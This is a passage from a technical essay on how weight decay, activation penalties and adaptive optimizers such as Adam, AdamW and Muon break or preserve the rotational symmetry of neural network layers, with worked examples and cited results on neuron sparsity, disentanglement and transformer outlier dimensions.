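The per-coordinate gains in RMSNorm create a similar product. If αᵢ is the gain for coordinate i of the residual stream and wᵢ is the column of the next matrix that reads this coordinate, the function depends on αᵢ and wᵢ only through their product mᵢ = αᵢwᵢ. By the same inequality, the smallest value of (αᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²)/2 for a given mᵢ is ‖mᵢ‖. Ziyin and Wang prove the general version of this step, in which a single number multiplies a group of weights.

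Equal decay on gains and weights therefore penalizes the sum of the column lengths of M, the matrix with columns mᵢ. Rotating the stream can change this sum. For M = diag(2, 1), the sum is 3 in the original coordinates and 3.16 after a rotation by 45 degrees. It is lowest when the columns are perpendicular, which happens when each coordinate axis lies along a right singular vector of M. If M stretches all directions equally, every rotation gives the same sum.

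The result changes if training applies decay to the weights but not to the gains. For fixed gains, the penalty on the weights is Σ‖mᵢ‖²/αᵢ², another case of unequal coefficients, so the same ‖mᵢ‖ adds less to the penalty when the gain αᵢ is larger. But training can also increase the gains and shrink the weights, which lowers the penalty without changing the function, so the penalty alone has no minimum.

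These calculations cover one matrix, but a transformer's blocks share a residual stream, and different blocks may favor different orientations of it. The calculations show that L2 decay can break the rotational symmetry through the gains, but not how strongly it aligns a trained model with the coordinate axes.

### Weight decay on ReLU neurons

A ReLU fixes the neuron basis before any penalty acts. One can still rescale a neuron, by multiplying its incoming weights u by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights v by c. Weight decay selects the cheapest scale, where u and v have equal length and (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/2 equals ‖u‖‖v‖. At the best scales, half the sum of squared weights in a layer is therefore

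Σ ‖uₕ‖‖vₕ‖

with one term for each neuron h. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, prove the equivalence for networks with one hidden layer. If we rescale every incoming vector to length 1, the penalty becomes the sum of the lengths of the outgoing vectors. The lengths are not squared, so the penalty can set a whole outgoing vector to zero and remove its neuron. It works like an L1 penalty with neurons in place of single weights.

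Suppose three ReLU neurons are never active on the same input, and their best strengths ‖u‖‖v‖ without a penalty are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. If weight decay makes each strength p minimize (p − c)² + p/2, where c is its unpenalized value, the strengths become 0.75, 0.35 and 0, which removes the weakest neuron.

In *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, Parhi and Nowak (2023) show that the balance between incoming and outgoing weights holds for ReLU neurons in any network architecture if the weights minimize the loss with weight decay. They trace an early version of the result to 1998 and its rediscovery to 2015.

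Without the ReLU, the formula no longer favors the neuron basis. Suppose the earlier two-neuron layer outputs the single signal it carries. The two neurons' terms are 1 and 0 when one neuron is silent, and 0.5 each after a 45-degree rotation, so they add up to 1 in both cases. Neyshabur and colleagues note that with linear neurons, this sum over neurons is equivalent to the nuclear norm.

Ties like this also occur in ReLU layers. One neuron with strength 1 incurs the same L2 penalty as two neurons with strength 0.5 each and the same incoming direction, and the pair computes the same function as the single neuron. Weight decay thus discourages using many different directions, but it doesn't favor one neuron per direction over several.

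This is easiest to see in networks with one input and one output, where each ReLU neuron adds a bend to a piecewise linear function. Parhi and Nowak show that if the neurons' biases are exempt from decay, the penalty equals the total absolute change in slope. A change of 0.4 at one point adds 0.4 to the penalty, however many neurons share it. They also show that if the network has a direct linear path from input to output, at least one optimal solution has fewer neurons than there are data points, though solutions with more neurons can be equally good.

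In deeper networks, weight decay can favor concentrating a function in one subnetwork over splitting it across several. According to *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022), when a network's output is the sum of separate subnetworks with L layers each, weight decay acts like a sparsity penalty with exponent 2/L on the subnetworks' strengths. This follows from the same inequality with more factors, since the smallest average of L squares with a given product w is |w|^(2/L). For L = 4, a subnetwork of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two copies of strength 0.5 have a penalty of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total.

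Training may not reach the sparse solutions. *PathProx* (2022) states that gradient descent with weight decay seldom does, and proposes an algorithm that applies the unsquared penalty directly. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which weight decay did lead to sparsity in neurons after many iterations. The length of training may explain much of the difference.

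Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, followed the process in a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained on four data points to learn a function with two bends. The network fit the data by epoch 447, while its neurons still pointed in many directions. Their strengths stabilized only around epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 the active neurons had gathered into tight groups that closely reproduced the target function. The test loss also fell long after the training loss had reached its minimum.

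Weight decay causes this slow second phase by preventing an exact fit. The small remaining error is correlated with some neuron directions more than others, and it turns the active neurons towards a limited number of those directions. The error doesn't affect a neuron that is inactive on all the data, so that neuron's direction stays fixed and its strength decays exponentially. This leaves a mixture of inactive neurons and groups of near-duplicates, which is consistent with the L2 penalty being the same for one neuron as for several parallel ones with the same combined output.

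Xu and colleagues also report that strong weight decay made the rows of a transformer's query and key matrices nearly parallel, which is a sign of very low rank. These matrices have no ReLU after them, so the result is compatible with the earlier analysis of linear layers, in which weight decay reduces rank but does not choose axes.

### Activations that cannot be negative

The next case combines an L2 penalty on activations with a sign constraint. Here, a linear layer with biases represents independent sources, each ranging from −1 to 1 with mean zero. Without the sign constraint, the layer needs no bias, and rotating it doesn't change the average sum of squared activations.

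Now suppose no activation may be negative. A neuron that carries s₁ + s₂ can receive −2 from its sources, so it needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4. Two neurons that carry s₁ and s₂ separately each need a bias of 1, and the squares add up to 2. The total variance is the same in both cases, so the L2 penalty is lower when the sources are separated.

The comparison also works for complete two-neuron codes. If we rotate the layer by an angle t, each neuron needs a bias of |cos t| + |sin t|, and the squared biases add up to

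2(|cos t| + |sin t|)²

This is 2 when each neuron carries one source and 4 at 45 degrees. Because activities must be nonnegative, each neuron needs a bias equal to the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, so the L2 activity cost now contains an L1 norm. The set of nonnegative vectors has its edges on the coordinate axes, and most rotations move part of the set outside its original boundaries.

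Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove that in the linear, nonnegative codes with the lowest activity cost for a fixed total variance, each neuron encodes at most one source. The sources can have any distribution if they are independent and have the same variance and the same symmetric range. The paper extends this result to networks that receive only a rotated mixture of the sources and must reconstruct that mixture, with the size of the output weights held fixed. Minimizing the activity cost then leads the network to undo the mixing.

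The second theorem fails without the restriction to linear codes. The published version omitted this restriction, and a later correction gives a counterexample with two uniform sources and four ReLU neurons. For each of the mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, one neuron carries the positive part and another carries the negative part with its sign flipped, so no biases are needed. The average activity penalty is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with output weights of the same size.

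Every rotation of this four-neuron code has the same L2 activity penalty, including the one where each neuron carries the positive or negative half of a single source. The squared activations of each pair add up to the square of the value the pair carries, and rotation preserves the sum of those squares. So with a ReLU and enough neurons, the penalty can again stay the same under rotation. The same four perpendicular neurons appeared in the autoencoders for circular data.

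The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of six independent, uniformly distributed sources. In shallow linear networks, neurons specialized in single sources only when training combined nonnegativity with penalties on both activations and weights. Removing any one of these three constraints led to neurons that mixed sources. Deep ReLU networks separated the sources in every layer when the data were linear mixtures, but only in later layers when the mixtures were nonlinear. Sparsity constraints did not separate the sources, which agrees with the earlier calculation that the L1 activation penalty for two uniform sources is slightly lower when neurons mix them.

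### Which sources get separate neurons

Independence turns out to be a stronger condition than necessary. What matters for the bias is how low a combination of sources can go, which depends on whether their extreme values occur together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, find the exact condition for linear autoencoders that reconstruct the sources perfectly, with nonnegative activations and L2 penalties on activations and weights. Shift each source to have mean zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best code has at most one source per neuron if and only if

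(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ wⱼ²(min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes two or more sources. The minima are over the dataset, the angle brackets denote averages, and the middle sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sources. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side contains the squared biases of separate neurons. The strength of the weight penalty does not appear. For a given size of each source's code, separate neurons already minimize the weight cost, so the activity cost decides.

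For two uncorrelated sources ranging from −1 to 1, the shape of the region that the data occupy can reverse the result:

| Shape of the data | Squared biases, separate neurons | Squared biases, rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Square with corners at (±1, ±1) | 2 | 4 |
| Circle of radius 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 2 | 1 |

The diamond is a rotated square, and the best neurons align with its sides. In Dorrell and colleagues' geometric version of the condition, the sources get separate neurons if the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region containing them) encloses an ellipse computed from the sources' minima and correlations. In all three rows of the table, this ellipse is the circle of radius 1. The square data's hull encloses it, the circular data's hull coincides with it, and the diamond data's hull lies inside it.

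Correlated sources can still get separate neurons. Suppose each source is 1 or −1, and they agree 90% of the time, so that the average of s₁s₂ is 0.8. All four combinations of values still occur. For w = (1, −1), the left side of the condition is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the right side is 2. The penalty therefore favors separate neurons, even though the principal directions of the data are the two diagonals.

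Uncorrelated sources can also mix. The signals cos t and cos 2t have zero correlation over a full cycle, but when the first is at its minimum of −1, the second is at its maximum of 1. A neuron that carries cos t + 0.25 cos 2t therefore needs a bias of only 0.75. Its squared bias is 0.56, compared with a total of 1.06 if separate neurons carried the two terms. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their activations back into themselves at each time step) to produce two frequencies. The neurons mixed the frequencies when one was twice the other and separated them when their ratio was irrational. With an irrational ratio, the two signals eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of their values.

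A single data point can determine whether the condition holds. Dorrell and colleagues constructed two datasets that differed by one point. When the point was included, the convex hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron in the trained network carried one source, but when it was left out, some neurons carried both. Across many other datasets, the condition correctly predicted which networks would mix their sources, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

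This sensitivity comes partly from the requirement of perfect reconstruction. In another example, the data were the four corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. With a strong penalty on reconstruction errors, the neurons separated the sources. With a weaker one, the network did better by reconstructing the rare corner poorly and mixing the sources. For activity penalties other than L2, Dorrell and colleagues prove that sources get separate neurons if their extremes occur in all combinations and the penalty's exponent is greater than 1. For an L1 penalty, the proof does not rule out a tie, because a mixed neuron with a bias of 2 is penalized as much as two neurons with a bias of 1 each.

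They then tested whether the pattern carries over to a nonlinear task. A network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons received a 9-by-9 image with one bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. With L2 penalties on weights and activations, and all combinations of "what" and "where" equally common, separate groups of neurons came to represent the two. In networks without the penalties and the nonnegativity constraint, neurons mixed them.

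Removing combinations from one corner of the 9-by-9 table of "what" and "where" values made neurons mix the two, but removing just one combination did not. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing either. Repeating examples to create a correlation, while keeping every combination, caused less mixing than removing a corner did at the same level of statistical dependence. Adam's updates are not equivariant under rotations, but Dorrell and colleagues used Adam for every version of the data, so the optimizer alone cannot explain why removing a corner had a larger effect than the other changes.

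## Weight decay inside Adam and outside it

Adam breaks the rotational symmetry of a hidden layer, and neither common form of weight decay restores it. One form adds an L2 penalty to the loss. Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient separately for each coordinate, so some coordinates shrink faster than others. The other form, AdamW, applies the decay outside this rescaling and shrinks every weight by the same fraction. This shrinkage has no preferred axes, but the symmetry stays broken because Adam still rescales the loss gradient for each coordinate.

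### Adam's update, step by step

Let w be the vector of all weights. At step t, Adam computes the gradient g of the loss on a batch and updates two running averages, which both start at zero:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g² means that each entry is squared separately. The first average is a smoothed gradient, and the second tracks the typical squared size of each weight's gradient. Since both are too small early in training, Adam corrects them to m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). It then moves the weights:

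w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The square root and the division also act on each entry separately. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, with ε = 10⁻⁸ to prevent division by zero.

Rotating every gradient rotates m in the same way, but it doesn't rotate v, because v averages the squares of the gradient's entries. For example, squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), but rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). Singh traces Adam's lack of equivariance to this squaring step. Signed permutations don't cause this problem, because entries can be reordered before or after squaring with the same result, and sign flips carry over to m but disappear from v.

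The effect is clearest at the first step, where m̂ = g and v̂ = g². If we ignore ε, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η, against the sign of its gradient. For the gradient (3, 1), the step is −η(1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again −η(1, 1). Converted back to the original coordinates, that step is −η(1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move.

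The same thing happens in the two-matrix network with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = (1, 1), which outputs 3 for the input (1, 1). If training has to lower this output, one Adam step with η = 0.01 lowers it to 2.930. If we first rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, the step lowers it only to 2.944, so two networks that computed the same function before the step compute different functions after it. To first order, the drop is η times the sum of the absolute values of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. This sum is 7 before the rotation and 5.66 after it. Under gradient descent, the drop depends instead on the sum of the squared derivatives, which is 9 in both cases.

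Singh proves that if an update rule applies one fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the gradient, the update does not always rotate with the gradient. Suppose it did. A zero gradient is unchanged by every rotation, so its update must be too, which means φ(0) = 0. Rotating the gradient (a, 0) by an angle t makes its first entry a cos t, and the update (φ(a), 0) must rotate by the same angle. Therefore φ(a cos t) = φ(a) cos t for every a and t, which forces φ to be linear. Like Adam, the optimizers RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor produce updates that do not always rotate with the gradient. Adafactor's nonlinearity comes from the statistics it uses for rescaling.

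Adaptive step sizes are compatible with the symmetry if they come from quantities that a rotation preserves. For updates that use only the current gradient G of W₁, Singh's characterization amounts to

update = G · H(GᵀG)

where H can be any matrix-valued function. GᵀG contains the inner products between the columns of G, and rotating the hidden layer leaves them unchanged. One can therefore keep a separate step size for each input, based on the length of that input's gradient column, but not for each hidden neuron. Singh's scalar-Adam goes further and shares one second-moment value across all weights.

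Other researchers change the coordinates or the rescaling. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* restores rotation invariance by reparameterizing the problem before running the adaptive method. It finds that without this change, even a small rotation of the data can make the method learn a worse linear classifier than gradient descent does. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, constructs a variant of Adam with equivariant updates.

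An optimizer can be equivariant under rotations without being equivariant under every change that preserves the model's function. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) proves that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent, is equivariant under rescalings that multiply one matrix by c and divide its partner by c. For a model with the output ab, one Adam step from (1, 1) and one from (c, 1/c) give outputs that differ by η(c + 1/c − 2), which is 8.1η when c = 10.

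### An L2 penalty inside the rescaling

With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the gradient of the objective is g + λw. Common implementations of Adam with L2 regularization use this sum in place of g in every line of the update. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW as an alternative. AdamW computes m and v from the data gradient alone and subtracts the decay separately:

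w ← w − η[m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λw]

Their original version does not multiply λw by the learning rate, but PyTorch's does, as in this formula.

Loshchilov and Hutter prove that an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay are identical for plain SGD, once the coefficient is adjusted for the learning rate. Their second proposition covers optimizers that multiply the gradient by a matrix M before taking a step. The L2 penalty then contributes a multiple of Mw to the step, while decoupled decay contributes a multiple of w. These can agree for every w only if M is a multiple of the identity, so no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay in an optimizer like Adam, which rescales different weights differently.

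Take w = (1, 1), and suppose the typical gradient size is 0.1 for the first weight and 10 for the second. Ignoring the penalty's own effect on the running averages, the two forms shrink the weights in these proportions:

| Form of decay | Shrinkage of w = (1, 1), up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty inside Adam | (10, 0.1) |
| Decoupled decay | (1, 1) |

Decoupled decay pulls w straight towards the origin. The coupled penalty shrinks the first weight 100 times as fast as the second, so it pulls w almost along the first axis, about 44 degrees from the direction of the origin.

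This direction depends on the coordinates. If the two gradients are uncorrelated and we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, both new coordinates have a typical gradient size of 7.07. The coupled shrinkage is then proportional to (0.14, 0.14) in the original coordinates, which points at the origin. The penalty has the same value in both coordinate systems, but its effect on the weights changes in size and direction. Decoupled decay gives (1, 1) in both cases.

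This calculation is a simplification, because the penalty also enters m and v. With λ = 0.01, this hardly matters for the first weight: if its gradients average zero, the penalty raises the denominator only from 0.1 to about 0.1005. The effect is large for a weight that receives no gradient from the data, because m̂ is then close to λw and √v̂ is close to λ|w|. The first update therefore shrinks the weight by about η regardless of λ, as long as λ|w| is well above ε. Weights of 1 and 0.01 initially shrink by the same amount, as they would under an L1 penalty. An L2 penalty inside Adam can thus produce the axis-dependent shrinkage of an L1 penalty, even though rotation doesn't change the L2 penalty's value.

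Loshchilov and Hutter were motivated by accuracy rather than symmetry. In long training runs on image classification, AdamW's test error was 15% lower than that of Adam with an L2 penalty. In one search over settings, the L2 penalty gave Adam essentially no benefit.

### What decoupling restores

Write A(g) for the step that Adam computes from its gradient history. A rotation of the hidden layer also acts as a rotation R on the vector of all weights. If we start from Rw, one AdamW step gives

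(1 − ηλ)Rw − ηA(Rg)

and an equivariant optimizer would instead reach

(1 − ηλ)Rw − ηR A(g)

The decay terms are equal, so the discrepancy is η[R A(g) − A(Rg)]. This does not contain λ, so decoupled decay does not change the departure from equivariance in this step. It can still affect how far two copies drift apart later, because it changes their weights and hence their gradients.

| Training rule | Decay rotates with the weights | Gradient step rotates with the weights | Equivariant |
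|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with L2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adam with L2 | No | No | No |
| AdamW | Yes | No | No |
| Scalar-Adam with decoupled decay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Singh reaches the same conclusion in August 2026, writing that decay "moves no optimizer across the test". *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection with vision-language models, lists Adam, but not weight decay, among the main algorithmic reasons two equivalent parameterizations could train differently.

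The third proposition of Loshchilov and Hutter adds a complication. Suppose the denominators in Adam's update were fixed numbers s₁, s₂ and so on. Decoupled decay would then be equivalent to adding the penalty

(λ/2)(s₁w₁² + s₂w₂² + …)

to the loss and running the same optimizer without decay. To check this, differentiate the penalty to get λsᵢwᵢ and divide by sᵢ, which leaves λwᵢ. In the example, the coefficient on the second weight is 100 times that on the first. Unequal coefficients make an L2 penalty basis-dependent, so here an isotropic decay step combines with an anisotropic gradient step to minimize an objective that has axes.

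With the same fixed denominators, a coupled L2 penalty does the opposite. Its shrinkage depends on the axes, but the weights come to rest only where g + λw = 0, a condition the denominators do not affect. These points are the stationary points of a rotation-invariant objective, though Adam's path still determines which of them training reaches. Decoupling therefore makes the decay step isotropic but makes the set of possible resting points depend on the axes. In real training the denominators change at every step, so finding AdamW's resting points requires a different argument.

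### Why AdamW's limit is a box

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a result that seems to contradict the isotropy of decoupled decay. Suppose AdamW trains on the full dataset at every step, with β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1 and learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum. If the weights converge, the limit is a KKT point of the problem

minimize the loss, subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight

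The allowed region is a box with its faces perpendicular to the coordinate axes, so it changes under most rotations.

A KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. For this box, every weight strictly between −1/λ and 1/λ must have a zero gradient. A weight at either limit may have a nonzero gradient, but only if gradient descent would push it out of the box. If the loss is convex, a KKT point minimizes it within the box. Otherwise, the point may be only a local minimum or a saddle point.

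The box comes from Adam's step, not from the decay. With a steady gradient, m̂ approaches g and √v̂ approaches |g|, so Adam's step approaches the sign of each gradient entry. Xie and Li start their analysis from this simpler rule, sign descent. With decoupled decay, it is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ · (−sign(g)/λ)

If all gradients are nonzero, −sign(g)/λ is a corner of the box, and each step moves w a fraction ηλ of the way towards it, so if w starts inside the box, it never leaves. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the point in an allowed region that minimizes a linear approximation to the loss and moves part of the way there.

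Replacing the sign by the gradient divided by its length gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ · (−g/(λ‖g‖))

The decay is the same as before, but the target now lies on a sphere of radius 1/λ, and the allowed region is a ball. Xie and Li prove that, in general, the norm that defines the steepest descent step also defines the allowed region.

For example, let the loss be ½‖w − (3, 1)‖² and λ = 0.5, so that the bound is 2. We can compare the limits when training runs in the original coordinates and in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, expressing both results in the original coordinates:

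| Gradient step | What decay amounts to | Limit, original coordinates | Limit, rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient | An L2 penalty | (2, 0.67) | (2, 0.67) |
| The gradient at length 1 | A ball of radius 2 | (1.90, 0.63) | (1.90, 0.63) |
| The sign of each entry | A box with bounds ±2 | (2, 1) | (2.41, 0.41) |

All three rules shrink the weights by the same fraction, and only the sign step makes the answer depend on the coordinates.

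The box privileges the neuron basis but does not favor alignment with it. A unit vector with 1,000 entries has a largest entry of 1 if it lies along an axis and 0.032 if all its entries have the same size, so when the bound matters, it excludes aligned vectors first. If we limit the weights of the two-neuron copying network to 0.8, the solution W₁ = W₂ = I is no longer allowed. Rescaling the neurons cannot help, because lowering an entry of W₁ raises the matching entry of W₂. With the hidden layer rotated by 45 degrees, every weight has size 0.71 and the network can still copy its input exactly, although its L1 penalty is higher than that of the excluded solution.

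Xie and Li tested the 1/λ bound on a two-layer transformer trained on the full dataset at each step, with λ set to 1 and 2. When β₁ and β₂ were equal, or when β₂ was 0.95, AdamW's largest weight settled below 1/λ, while Adam's kept growing. With the defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, AdamW's largest weight exceeded the bound. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes only the limit of a run that converges. The default β₂ averages over too many steps to keep the weights within the bound at that learning rate.

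Gradient noise makes the bound less relevant in ordinary training. It increases the denominator √v̂ without increasing the average gradient in the numerator. If a weight's gradient has a constant mean μ and its noise has a standard deviation of 10μ, the average step is about a tenth of its noiseless size, so the weight would settle at about a tenth of 1/λ. Xie and Li think weights are unlikely to reach the bound when gradient noise is large. The bound explains how AdamW can favor particular axes even though its decay does not, but it is little help in estimating the typical size of trained weights.

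### Muon with the same decay

Muon is a recent optimizer that acts on whole matrices. For a weight matrix whose smoothed gradient has singular value decomposition USVᵀ, Muon steps in the direction of −UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. In practice it approximates UVᵀ iteratively. The step rotates with the weights, as the decay rule of Andriianov and colleagues does, because both are built from UVᵀ, and this holds for matrices that write to the layer and for those that read from it.

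Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show what decoupled decay adds. Under conditions on the loss and the learning rates, Muon's weights converge to KKT points of the problem

minimize the loss, subject to ‖W‖_op ≤ 1/λ

where ‖W‖_op, the spectral norm, is the largest singular value of W. Unlike Xie and Li, they do not have to assume that the run converges, and their proof covers training on random batches. The constraint is invariant because W and RW have the same singular values.

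Their argument for the bound itself applies to any optimizer with updates of limited size. Let each step be W ← W + η(O − λW), where the norm of O is at most b, and suppose ηλ ≤ 1. By the triangle inequality,

new norm − b/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(old norm − b/λ)

Any excess over b/λ therefore shrinks exponentially. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it halves about every 6,900 steps. The decay coefficient λ scales the region, and the norm that limits O determines its shape. That norm is the largest absolute entry for sign descent and the largest singular value for Muon. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes related work by Sfyraki and Wang, who show that Muon with decoupled decay is a Frank–Wolfe method that uses random batches and constrains the weights to a spectral-norm ball.

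In the copying network, every rotation has singular values of 1. Limiting the singular values to 0.8 therefore prevents exact copying at every angle, whereas the box with the same bound prevents it at 0 degrees but not at 45. Muon also remains equivariant with a coupled L2 penalty, because the penalty's gradient λW rotates with the gradient of the loss. Whether the decay is inside or outside the optimizer affects the symmetry only if the optimizer's rescaling depends on the coordinate axes.

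### The other meaning of rotation: how weight vectors turn

In research on weight decay, "rotation" can also mean the turning of a neuron's vector of incoming weights during training, which is unrelated to changing the basis of a hidden layer. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) studies the angle by which this vector turns in one training step. Updates tend to lengthen the vector and decay shortens it, until the two effects balance and its length and average angle per step are stable.

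For AdamW, we can derive the balance by treating the updates as random and, on average, perpendicular to the weights. Adam's rescaling means that one batch's gradient eventually moves each weight by about η, including the part that momentum carries into later steps. For a vector of n weights, the average squared length L² therefore changes according to

L² ← (1 − ηλ)²L² + η²n

and settles at about ηn/(2λ). The average angle per step is about

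√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

With n = 1,000, η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the vector has length 2.24 and turns by 0.19 degrees per step. A typical weight has size 0.07, while the box's bound for the same λ is 10.

These formulas do not depend on the size of the gradients, but with a coupled L2 penalty, a gradient 1,000 times as large makes the vector turn a tenth as fast. In an image classifier trained with Adam and an L2 penalty, Kosson and colleagues measured turning speeds that differed by a factor of about 30 between layers, while under AdamW all layers turned at similar speeds. Making the layers turn at equal speeds under Adam with L2 roughly closed its accuracy gap with AdamW, which suggests that balanced turning explains much of AdamW's advantage.

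None of this selects a basis, because the equilibrium determines a weight vector's length and how fast it turns, but not its direction. A vector can turn by 0.19 degrees per step whether it is near a coordinate axis or far from all of them. If we rotate the hidden layer by the same R throughout a run, the length of the whole weight matrix and the angle between its successive values stay the same.

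The lengths of individual neurons' weight vectors do depend on the basis. The rows of diag(2, 1) have lengths 2 and 1, but after a 45-degree rotation both have length 1.58. AdamW tends to equalize these lengths because Adam rescales each weight separately, so this tendency comes from the gradient step. Equal lengths also don't indicate alignment, since the rows of the identity matrix have equal lengths before and after any rotation.

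*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) questions part of this account. To test whether the component of the update perpendicular to the weights matters, Chou removed its contribution to the weight norms while training an image model. The norms barely changed, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW. Chou instead derives the stable norm by assuming that updates eventually become independent of the weights, which gives the same relationship between L², η and λ.

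The relationship implies that weights shrink when the learning rate η falls and λ stays fixed. A tenfold drop in η reduces the equilibrium length by a factor of 3.2. Chou's correction lowers λ in proportion to η, which keeps the length constant and makes the fraction removed per step, ηλ, proportional to η². In a 124-million-parameter language model trained with Scion, an optimizer that can use a different norm for each layer, the correction stabilized the norms and lowered the validation loss slightly, from 2.846 to 2.838. For AdamW on images, accuracy was about the same with and without the correction.

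The correction changes the size of the decay over time but still multiplies every weight in a matrix by the same number, so it commutes with rotations as ordinary decoupled decay does. The optimizer's step can still break the symmetry in that language model. Most layers used a Muon-style step, which is equivariant, but the token embeddings and the output layer used a step based on the sign of each entry. Those weights write to and read from the residual stream, so the sign step gives the stream's coordinates a special role regardless of the decay schedule.

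## What optimizers do to the basis of trained transformers

Training transformers with Adam makes a few coordinates of the residual stream grow far larger than the rest. These outliers mostly disappear when training uses SGD or runs Adam in rotated coordinates. The evidence that features line up with single coordinates is much weaker, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of weight decay.

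### Outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times as large as in any other coordinate. This would be very unlikely if the stream had a random orientation, because a feature would then contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or less than 3% in a stream of width 1,280.

Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of that width. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions.

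LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations, because it treats coordinates differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain and therefore no preferred axes. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Rounding error was another possible cause. Adding a small floating-point number to a large one loses precision, so training might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, as described earlier, but rounding could still matter during training. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training two models with fixed random rotations built in.

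In the first model, every block's output passes through the same rotation R before entering the stream, and every block applies Rᵀ when it reads the stream. With a single-gain RMSNorm, the two rotations cancel except for rounding error, so the model should train like the baseline. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but after the rotation back, the activations were about as heavy-tailed as in the baseline. The outliers therefore followed the coordinates of the weight matrices rather than the coordinates in which the stream is summed.

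In the second model, each read and each write had its own random rotation, so a coordinate of one weight matrix corresponded to an unrelated direction in the next. The stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the inputs to the feed-forward layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Large outliers therefore seem to require many matrices that share the same coordinates. Both models matched the baseline's loss, which suggests that outliers are an unnecessary side effect of training.

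Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest source of basis dependence they had not ruled out. They did not test this by changing the optimizer, and they wrote that some other mechanism might be involved.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple synthetic stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model.

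*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers on GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. RMSProp rescales each weight's gradient but has no momentum, so the rescaling alone can produce outliers. The SGD model had the highest perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so it might have lacked outliers partly because it had learned less. The results from the 12-million-parameter model largely rule out this explanation, since both of its runs reached the same loss.

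The small-model experiment shows that Adam can cause outliers in an architecture that does not develop them under SGD. It does not establish how large the effect is in a model a thousand times the size, or which parts of the architecture amplify it. The two networks were compared at equal loss, but the SGD run was much longer, and networks with the same average loss may have learned different things.

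*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compares the optimizers on image classifiers without attention, for which SGD can converge as fast as Adam. This avoids the difference in speed, and SGD again produced smaller outliers. Together with the language model results, this is strong evidence that Adam is a cause of large coordinates.

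### Running Adam in another basis

Switching to SGD removes Adam's adaptive step sizes altogether. A more specific test keeps them but changes the coordinates in which Adam computes them. Kaul and colleagues do this with OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by an orthogonal matrix Q, updates Adam's running averages in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back:

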